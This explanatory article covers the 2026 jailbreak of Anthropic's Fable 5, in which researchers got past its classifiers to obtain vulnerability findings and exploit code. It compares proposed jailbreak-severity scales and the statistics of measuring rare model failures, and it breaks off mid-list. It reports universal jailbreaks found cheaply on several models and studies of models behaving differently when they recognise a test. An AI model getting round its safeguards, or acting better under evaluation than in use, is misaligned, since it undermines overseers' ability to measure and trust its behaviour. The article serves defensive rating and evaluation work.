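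Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic gave it stronger classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous-looking requests and answers.

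Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past those safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else. The officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

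The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of the next day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official who said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At least five other companies had called officials by then.

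The Commerce Department's export-control directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the department restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited number of trusted users on 26 June. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments Anthropic had made. The model's return is therefore poor evidence that the government had accepted Anthropic's view of the jailbreak.

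### What each side knew

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that Friday, called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning that it unlocked one specific behaviour rather than a wide range. Anthropic had seen a demonstration and a report that it believed was the basis for the directive. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

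Anthropic later backed this up with tests. Three less capable models (Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. According to The Decoder, more than 100 security experts and technology executives made a similar argument in an open letter, saying that Anthropic's models are good at finding security flaws but other models are too.

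The government has put much less on record. Its letter gave no specific reasons, and Anthropic said that day that officials had offered only "verbal evidence". The fullest public account is a 13 June post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, which Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails between Fable 5 and the full abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. An official also told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level.

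Officials may have had other worries. Tom's Hardware, citing the news outlet Semafor, reports that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that nobody had raised this suspicion in the conversations about the Fable jailbreak.

The dispute was partly about what to rate. Anthropic rated the output that the Amazon researchers had obtained, while Sacks rated what an attacker could do if the same technique gave access to everything the model knew. Anthropic's tests are good evidence about the output but weaker evidence about the technique, because a comparison on vulnerabilities that weaker models can find doesn't show how the technique would do on harder ones that those models miss. Someone would have to test it on those. Anthropic did say that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and testers had spent thousands of hours on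 Fable 5 before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Sacks's argument is too broad because it applies to almost any jailbreak of a powerful model. If every jailbreak counts as access to the whole model, then every jailbreak is an emergency, and no developer knows how to build a model that can't be jailbroken. Anthropic said that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

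Overrating a jailbreak can also lead to safeguards that disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. If the vulnerabilities were as easy to find as Anthropic says, the classifier disrupts programmers' work while doing little to hinder attackers.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

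Anthropic is developing the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It outlined the scale on the day the controls ended and published a fuller draft in July. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and a rater scores each one on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | Output at the level of an expert, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
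| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets, tasks or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker beyond the tools already available. Anthropic lowers this score when much of the output is wrong and only an expert can tell which parts are right. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 possible vulnerabilities and only two are real. A novice can't pick out the two, and an expert has to check all 50, so neither gains much.

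The axes also separate hacking skill from prompting skill. Capability gain depends on how much the output helps someone who already knows about hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how much the attacker must know about prompting language models. A jailbreak could require a very patient prompter and still produce something an experienced hacker would value.

The rater adds the four scores, and the total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes more sense on such a scale than in AIVSS. If each extra point tripled the risk, two extra points would multiply it by nine, so adding scores would amount to multiplying risks, as the expected-harm formula does. But this works only if a point for discoverability multiplies the risk by about as much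 as a point for capability gain, which Anthropic has not shown.

Two rules limit the arithmetic. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum. The rater can raise the level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it:

- One output is dangerous enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.
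- The developer has no fix that it can make soon.
- The jailbreak becomes much worse in combination with other unfixed flaws.

The ban on lowering a level is sensible, because developers have a motive to understate the severity of jailbreaks. It would stop a manager from changing a "high" to a "medium" just before a product launch. But it applies only after someone has scored the axes, and a rater can still get a low result by scoring capability gain as zero. It is also unclear whether anyone may raise the level of a jailbreak that stopped at zero.

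Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a notorious vulnerability in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been severe. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but capability gain is measured against a baseline of what attackers can do without the jailbreak, and that baseline is now higher.

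Anthropic uses the same reasoning to decide what Fable 5's classifiers should block. It tries to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models would miss, but lets it find those that many models can find, because defenders need to find and fix them.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. Sacks would presumably have disputed that zero, so the scale would not have settled the argument. But both sides could have checked the score by running the same task on other models, which takes hours rather than weeks.

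### The CNAS axes

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) came out on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank, and it wrote for the US government rather than for developers. It proposes judging a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Universality:** whether it works for a single prompt, for many in one field, or across several fields.
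- **Depth:** whether it works for one exchange, for a longer conversation, or for an agent carrying out a long task.
- **Unlocks:** how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available material to severe harm that would otherwise be out of reach.
- **Diffusion:** how many people can obtain or reproduce it, from one sophisticated team to anybody who can copy a published prompt.

CJS has no separate axis for depth. Depth matters because a model that answers one forbidden question is less useful to an attacker than an agent that works through an attack for hours. It can also change quickly, so an early rating could be too low within days. CNAS cites Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, which reports that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agents' longer tasks within days.

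CNAS gives no numbers and no rule for combining the axes. It focuses more on procedure. Two US agencies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency (NSA), would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, try it on other developers' models and rate it. The government would then choose a response based on the rating, from requesting a patch to restricting the model to verified users or cutting off public access.

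That would have helped in June, when officials took one of the strongest measures on that list about a day after a phone call. There is no public record of anyone in government reproducing the jailbreak first.

### The Frontier Model Forum framework

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. In testimony that June, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six member firms: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

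Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four ratings, each from 0 to 3. Two measure severity and two measure likelihood.

| | Rating | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | As capable in an attack as a model without safeguards |
| Severity | Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack work, without redesign |
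| Likelihood | Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Likelihood | Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The ratings add up to a final grade from low to critical. Capability gain also sets a minimum and maximum grade, so a jailbreak that gives attackers no new capabilities can't rank highly just because it is easy to use.

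The two descriptions of capability gain can conflict. A jailbreak that removes every safeguard from an older model deserves a 3 under one description, because the model now performs as if it had no safeguards, and a 0 under the other, because attackers already have better tools. The 0 is presumably correct, since the Forum is interested in what a jailbreak adds. A rater should therefore compare the jailbroken model with outside tools first, then with its own unprotected version.

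Keeping severity separate from likelihood is useful because two jailbreaks with the same total score can need different handling. Suppose one scores 3 for gain, 3 for scope, and 0 for both ease of discovery and ease of use, while another scores 1, 1, 2 and 2. Both total 6. The developer should fix the first quietly and watch for leaks, because its discovery rating could jump from 0 to 3 the day someone posts it online. The second is already easy to find and use, so attackers may be trying it now, but they gain little when it works.

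The Forum stresses that a problem rated 0 can still be harmful, and that the company should deal with it through its usage policies and ordinary security ratings. Tom's Hardware gives the example of flooding a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals can already hire someone to do this, so a jailbroken model that does it equally well adds nothing, but one that does it better would get a higher rating.

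The framework clearly resembles CJS, and Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic contributed to the framework. The Forum advises against relying on version 1.0 yet. It plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December, according to Kumari in *Explained*.

### The moving baseline

All three proposals give a lower rating to a jailbreak when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. This is reasonable for a single company deciding what to fix first, but if every company reasons this way, each can put off fixing its own jailbreak because the others' systems give the same help.

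Suppose people can jailbreak five companies' models to write the same malware. Each company can truthfully say that its own jailbreak adds nothing, because an attacker would use one of the other four models instead. A rating based on what each jailbreak adds would give all five a zero, and the malware would stay available. Attackers would lose this help if all five companies fixed their models, but the rating doesn't capture that benefit because it measures only what one company can achieve alone.

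Tests by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs, show how easily an attacker could switch models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, on each of four leading models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity or biological weapons. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first cost about $58 to find on Grok and $278 on Gemini. FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200.

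Raters therefore need to know whether a model that helps only after a $58 jailbreak counts as an existing tool. In June Anthropic used the stricter comparison, pointing out that other models needed no bypass. Its draft refers to "comparable publicly deployed resources", which could be read either way. If jailbroken models count, the company with the weakest safeguards sets the baseline for everyone else, and a serious jailbreak of a well-protected model can be rated zero because a competitor's safeguards were weak. If they don't count, raters will overstate what an attacker gains, since criminals can easily afford $58.

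Measuring a jailbreak against the help other models already provide becomes circular when a new technique works on every model at once. Each company could say that the others' models now provide the same help, though they do so only because of the technique being rated. The baseline has to be what attackers could do before the technique existed. JEF avoids this problem because its score rises with the number of vendors and models affected, according to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

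There are good replies to these objections. Ratings are meant to prioritise work, and an engineer who blocks something that any search engine provides could have spent the time on a more serious flaw. Blocking also hurts defenders, who use the same abilities to find and repair flaws. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders. And when every tool can find a vulnerability, most organisations have often already patched it, so the harm has fallen along with the rating.

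The last reply works well for Log4Shell but less well for malware or extortion, where nobody can install a patch that ends the problem and there may be more victims as more people get better tools. In such cases, the rating could fall while harm grows.

One remedy is to record two ratings. The first would compare the jailbreak with everything attackers can already use, and the company would set its own priorities based on it. The second would estimate how much harm the output could do if no other AI model provided it. A jailbreak that rates low on the first and high on the second points to a problem the whole industry shares, so the report should go to every affected developer even if none of them treats it as urgent.

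Like a JEF score, a rating needs a date and a list of what the rater compared. The baseline can fall as well as rise. If the developers of Grok and Gemini repaired their safeguards, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that had scored zero because attackers could get the same help from those models could become valuable without any change in Fable 5. The baseline set by open models can't fall this way, because nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.

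The moving baseline makes sense only for people who would look for help elsewhere. A parent who asks for a child's dose would not go from one assistant to another looking for a wrong answer. If five assistants all give the same wrong dose of 330 milligrams, the error is more urgent, because a parent who checks with a second assistant will get that dose again.

### Who gives the rating

Under CJS, the developer would score jailbreaks of its own model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain about self-grading but support the scale. In the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse to grade reports against a common rubric. It would also notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how many jailbreaks it receives and how long fixes take.

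Resilient Cyber raises the same concern about ownership and suggests moving the work to an existing standards group, preferably OWASP's AIVSS project, of which its writer is a founding member. It also points out that the four CJS axes ignore what the jailbroken model is connected to. Developers often can't know this, so their customers would have to adjust the rating themselves. Resilient Cyber expects most won't, since most never did so with CVSS.

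Some developers may not take part. Techzine noted in the summer that OpenAI was missing from Anthropic's list of partners and doubted that Chinese companies would follow American rules. OpenAI is a member of the Forum, which helps address its absence from that list. But the Forum's June list of members doesn't include any Chinese developer or SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to break in FAR.AI's tests.

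It is practical to let developers rate a jailbreak first because they can run the model without its safeguards, search their logs for earlier uses of the technique and test a fix the same day. An outside body would need the same access to do as well. If the scale is public, other people can also check the developer's rating, at least where the developer shares the evidence behind it.

In June, however, everyone involved had a stake in the outcome. Anthropic had filed papers to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) described the possibility of the government switching off its models as a risk to those plans. The administration was already in a dispute with the company over military uses of its models, although Sacks denied any connection. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

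Neither Anthropic's draft nor the Forum's framework, as Tom's Hardware and Kumari describe it, names anyone to settle disagreements over a score. CNAS would have CAISI and the NSA do the rating, but they would not have looked neutral in June either. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the directive. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

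A panel with members from several developers, government and independent security firms might be harder to dismiss, provided that anyone with a stake in the model recused themselves. Before finishing version 1.0, the Forum could test this approach by having three such panels rate the Amazon report separately, using the same evidence and the same list of other tools. If they disagreed about whether the capability gain was zero, the Forum would know to rewrite the definition of capability gain first.

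## Measuring a failure rate by rerunning the report

To turn three transcripts into a failure rate, the dosing team has to ask the assistant the reporter's question many times, in the same words and in others, and count the wrong doses. The work has six steps:

1. Fix the model version, the product's standing instructions, its tools and the temperature, and record the date.
2. Send the reporter's exact prompt repeatedly to see whether the error still occurs.
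3. Write paraphrases and nearby cases, such as other medicines, other weights, and "2 stone 5" instead of "33 pounds".
4. Collect many answers to each version, starting a new conversation every time.
5. Label every answer as a right or wrong dose.
6. Calculate the failure rate and an interval around it.

A test can give the wrong failure rate if it differs from the real product. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, had a newer OpenAI model write the next answer, and used these answers to estimate how often the model would misbehave in real use. For one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the product. The team may also measure the wrong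 rate if the dosing assistant has a calculator in the product but not in the test.

### Why the reporter's prompt fails more often

People report the prompts that failed, so a reported prompt usually has a higher failure rate than others of its kind. Suppose parents ask about a dose using 40 phrasings, each equally often. One phrasing produces a wrong dose 12% of the time and each of the other 39 does so 0.1% of the time, for an average of about 0.4%. About 75% of the wrong doses then come from the bad phrasing. If the parents who get wrong doses report their prompts, those prompts will fail about 9% of the time on average when the team reruns them, or 23 times the overall rate. The gap will be even larger if a tester rewords the question until the system gives a wrong dose.

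Rerunning the exact prompt is still useful for confirming the flaw and later for testing a fix. But the team should report that prompt's failure rate separately, and include it in the average only if they would have chosen the same phrasing without having seen the report.

Developers' own tests can have the same bias by design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for prompts that OpenAI chose because existing models handled them badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

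Testing only one wording of a request can also miss failures. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 370 harmful requests, each in five wordings: the original English, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Depending on the model, 5–13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording but an unsafe one in at least one other. Repeating the original wording five times on two of the models revealed no new failures.

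Those percentages count requests that fail in at least one wording, which matters for an attacker who can keep rewording, but an ordinary user sends only one version. The average rate of unsafe answers varied much less, from about 8% to 13% across the five wordings, and no wording was the most dangerous for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the original wording had the highest rate, at 14.9%, and the mixed-language version had the lowest, at 6.5%. For the expected-harm formula, the dosing team needs the average over the wordings that parents use.

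The accuracy of that average depends on which phrasings the team chooses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two common sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. But the dosing error arises in ordinary use, so the team should draw its phrasings at random from its logs, with personal details removed, instead of asking engineers to imagine how a worried parent would word the question.

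### An interval for eight failures

Suppose the team runs 40 phrasings 50 times each and finds eight wrong doses in the 2,000 answers. The failure rate is 8 ÷ 2,000, or 0.4%, and the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 0.17% to 0.79%. If the true rate were 0.17%, the team would see eight or more failures only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 0.79%, they would see eight or fewer just as rarely.

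The earlier examples assumed a rate of 5%. At 0.4%, 20,000 questions a month would produce about 80 wrong doses instead of 1,000. With average phrasings, the reporter would need about 750 attempts to get three errors, so they probably either tried very many times or found an unusually bad phrasing.

If the team had found no failures, the true rate could still be above zero. The chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true rate. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

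p ≈ 3 / n

which statisticians call the rule of three. With 2,000 runs, the upper limit is 0.15%, and at that rate 20,000 questions would still produce 30 wrong doses.

Kaur applies the same reasoning to published safety tests. A model that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance of passing a 520-prompt test without a failure. Kaur still considers clean results useful, because 299 independent runs without a failure rule out a rate of 1% with 95% confidence. For much rarer failures, rerunning becomes impractical, and a team has to forecast them from the most failure-prone cases it can measure.

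### Repeated runs of the same phrasing

Both calculations assume that the 2,000 runs are independent, but how easy or hard a phrasing is affects all 50 answers to it. In the extreme case, each phrasing either always fails or never does, so 49 of its 50 runs add no information and the team has only 40 observations. With no failures in 40 observations, the failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

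Most cases fall between that extreme and full independence. Kaur gives the standard correction, the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per phrasing, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same phrasing. Suppose one phrasing fails five times, another twice and a third once. The correlation is then about 0.05, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, and the 2,000 runs carry about as much information as 580 independent ones. If all eight failures came from one phrasing, the correlation would be about 0.14, and the runs would carry about as much information as 250 independent ones.

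The design effect widens the exact interval by a factor of 1.86, its square root, which gives a rough range from about zero to 1.1%. Kaur warns against putting 580 into the exact formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. It is better to fit a beta-binomial model, which lets each phrasing have its own failure rate. The team could also resample whole phrasings, with all their answers, and see how much the rate changes.

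The team would do better still to run 400 phrasings five times each. The total would remain 2,000 runs, but the design effect would fall to 1.2, making them equivalent to about 1,670 independent runs.

A correlation of 0.05 may be too low an estimate. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models name in their answers, measured a correlation of 0.258 between answers to the same prompt, using 120 prompts with 20 answers each. Its 2,400 answers therefore provided about as much information as 407 independent answers.

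Studies of run-to-run variation also support using many phrasings. *The Instability of Safety* tested four small open models on 876 harmful prompts, with 20 runs per prompt at a range of temperatures. Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts had runs that did not all get the same label. The instability was concentrated in certain topics. With one of the models, 89% of copyright requests were unstable, but none of the self-harm requests were.

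*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports that when models always chose the most likely next token, only 12–58% of answers matched word for word between runs. The verdict changed in 1.0–4.3% of cases. Changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so a team needs only a few runs of each phrasing to estimate an average, but it needs many runs of a particular prompt to know whether that prompt is safe.

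Anyone who publishes a failure rate also has to say what it counts. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful results among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those answers were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts with a harmful result, with an interval of 0.33% to 3.09%, but not the share of harmful answers. A triage team would need the share of harmful answers, because answers are what users receive.

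### When the judge model makes mistakes

Reading 2,000 answers takes a person days, so the team might use a judge model, an AI model that labels other models' answers. Its sensitivity is the share of wrong doses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of right doses that it passes. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity sounds accurate, but these are the results to expect from the dosing run:

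| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 7.2 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Right dose | 12.0 | 1,980.0 | 1,992 |
| Total | 19.2 | 1,980.8 | 2,000 |

The judge flags about 19 answers, and most of the flags are mistakes, so the apparent failure rate is 0.95%, more than twice the true one. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes the same problem in an educational product, where real failures were so rare that a false-alarm rate of 1% could overwhelm the people reviewing the flags.

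The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, removes the expected false alarms and adds back the expected misses:

corrected rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the dosing run, this is (0.0095 + 0.994 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.994 − 1) = 0.0035 / 0.894, or about 0.39%.

The corrected figure is close to the true 0.4%, but it is very uncertain, because the team can only estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate as

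[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + r² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the flagged rate, r the corrected rate, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The number of answers in the run is n, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled to test the judge.

Suppose that when the team tested the judge, it caught 45 of 50 wrong doses and wrongly flagged three of 500 right ones. The 95% interval for the corrected rate runs from zero to about 1.3%, even before allowing for repeated phrasings. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. One more false alarm among the 500 right answers would lower the corrected rate from 0.39% to 0.17%, and a second would bring it below zero.

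Someone can read the 19 flagged answers in a few minutes and throw out the false alarms. The team then only has to estimate how often the judge misses a wrong answer, which it can do by giving the judge answers already known to be wrong. For the dosing flaw, the team may not need a judge, because a short program can extract the number of milligrams and compare it with the right dose.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle transactions, points out that when a judge flags nothing, the true failure rate could be anything unless people have also labelled some answers. If the judge catches 90% of wrong doses, no flags in 2,000 independent runs puts the upper limit on the true rate at 0.17%. The limit rises to 0.75% if the judge catches only 20%.

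### How accurate judges are in safety tests

Judges in published safety tests are often much less specific than 99.4%. For *SARSteer* (2025), human reviewers checked a judge's labels on 500 answers from models that process audio. The judge had flagged 43 of the 314 answers that the reviewers considered safe, a specificity of 86%. Such a judge would raise about 270 false alarms in the dosing run. A dosing judge should do better, though, because checking a dose is easier than deciding whether an answer is harmful.

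Published error rates may also need converting before they can be used in the correction. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, based on 270 answers. Both rates are shares of all 270, but the correction needs the share of safe answers wrongly flagged and the share of unsafe answers missed. The study's other figures imply that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both about 87%.

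False alarms are a particular problem when testers make many attempts at each request, because they usually count a success if the judge flags any one of the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that a judge had flagged as harmful, and people agreed that only 1,437 of them (22%) were. One attack in the study makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, it looked like the most successful attack but came last after a correction for false alarms.

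Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. This probably understates their general accuracy, because the selection included only answers that a judge had already flagged, which left out the easy refusals. But in the same study, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, so adding judges doesn't reliably fix the errors.

The judge's instructions can also change the measured failure rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm, and used one judge model to label six models' answers to 400 requests. Across the versions, the measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but varied by only about two percentage points for GPT-4.1. Zhang had no human labels to check which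 version was right. The dosing team should therefore choose one set of instructions before it tests the judge, and test the judge again if it changes them.

The judge should also be retested when the assistant's writing style changes. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change of style alone could raise the share of harmful answers missed by a judge by as much as 24 percentage points. Asking the same judge repeatedly does not help much. In one set of tests in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from one judge were worth fewer than two independent ratings, because the judge tended to repeat its mistakes.

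### When a model recognises a test

Even a perfectly labelled test can give the wrong failure rate if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes measuring recognition by counting how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it is being tested, or by asking it to tell test transcripts from real ones. Counting mentions can miss cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't say so, and a model that can tell the transcripts apart when asked may not act on that ability during a test.

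Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from saying that it was in a test. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. An ordinary test would underestimate such a model's failure rate, and more runs would narrow the interval around the estimate without correcting the error.

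Some outside evaluators now refuse to draw conclusions from low rates of misbehaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions one that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra and said the low rates it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

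One remedy is to make the test resemble real use. When Williams and colleagues had models continue real conversations, the models showed signs of recognising a test about as often as they did in real traffic, and much less often than in traditional tests. Outsiders rarely have access to a company's logs, but the method also gave useful, though weaker, results with public chat datasets. OpenAI still considers traditional tests better for rare, severe risks, which a sample of ordinary conversations may not contain.

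Test recognition probably matters less for the dosing error, which is a slip rather than something the assistant might hide. But an assistant could still do the conversion more carefully if the question looks like an exam. The team can check this by writing each question both as a tidy arithmetic problem and as a parent might type it at night with a feverish child, then comparing the failure rates.

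## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in tests

In 2,000 runs the dosing team saw the answer 330 milligrams eight times. It never saw 1,500 milligrams, the answer that a misplaced decimal point would give. If a failure has probability p in each use, and the uses are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose a failure has a one in 100 million chance of occurring each time a model is used. The chance of seeing it at least once is 0.002% in 2,000 tests, 1% in a million tests, and 99.995% in a billion uses. Over those billion uses, the team should expect about ten failures. People query language models billions of times a day (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*), so a failure this rare could happen daily.

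Ordinary test sets are far too small to catch very rare failures. The largest that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 prompts. No team can run a billion tests, but a team can measure how close the model comes to failing on each test query and extrapolate from the queries where it came closest.

### Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular token. They used three models that always chose the most likely next token, so each input had one fixed output. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per type of text, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

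One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs that are likely to cause the failure, then gives each one a lower weight to correct for having picked it too often. The other fits a probability distribution to the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and extrapolates from it to estimate how likely the failure is. Both beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling requires the tester to find inputs that cause the failure, which extrapolation does not.

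These experiments covered single tokens and artificial strings of text, so they are weak evidence about whole answers to real questions. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues this work with a method that splits a rare event into a sequence of more likely stages. If one input in ten reaches the first stage, one in ten of those reaches the next, and so on for six stages, the final event has a probability of one in a million.

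### Elicitation probability

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extrapolation to full-size models. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that a particular query produces the unwanted behaviour when the system samples an answer. A single answer shows only whether the behaviour occurred, but the elicitation probability can show that one safe-looking query is a thousand times more likely to produce it than another.

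They estimate it in three ways:

- Choose one sentence that would count as the failure, and multiply the probabilities that the model gives to its successive tokens. This takes a single pass through the model, but it misses every other way of saying the same thing.
- Choose a keyword in that sentence and read its probability after the words that lead up to it. This is just as cheap, but it assumes that an attacker can write the start of the model's answer.
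- Sample many answers and count how many contain the keyword. This comes closest to real use and costs much more.

For the dosing flaw, the team could read the probability that the model writes the wrong answer, "1500", after "The right dose in milligrams is". This would give the team a probability for every phrasing, even if the model never wrote the wrong answer in a test.

### Fitting a line to the highest scores

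Jones and colleagues then convert each elicitation probability p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

These are natural logarithms. A probability of 0.001 becomes −1.93, 0.1 becomes −0.83, and 0.9 becomes 2.25. The score has no upper limit, so every point on a line fitted to the scores converts back to a possible probability, whereas a line fitted to the probabilities would eventually pass 100%.

The forecast takes five steps:

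1. Calculate the scores of all the test queries and rank them.
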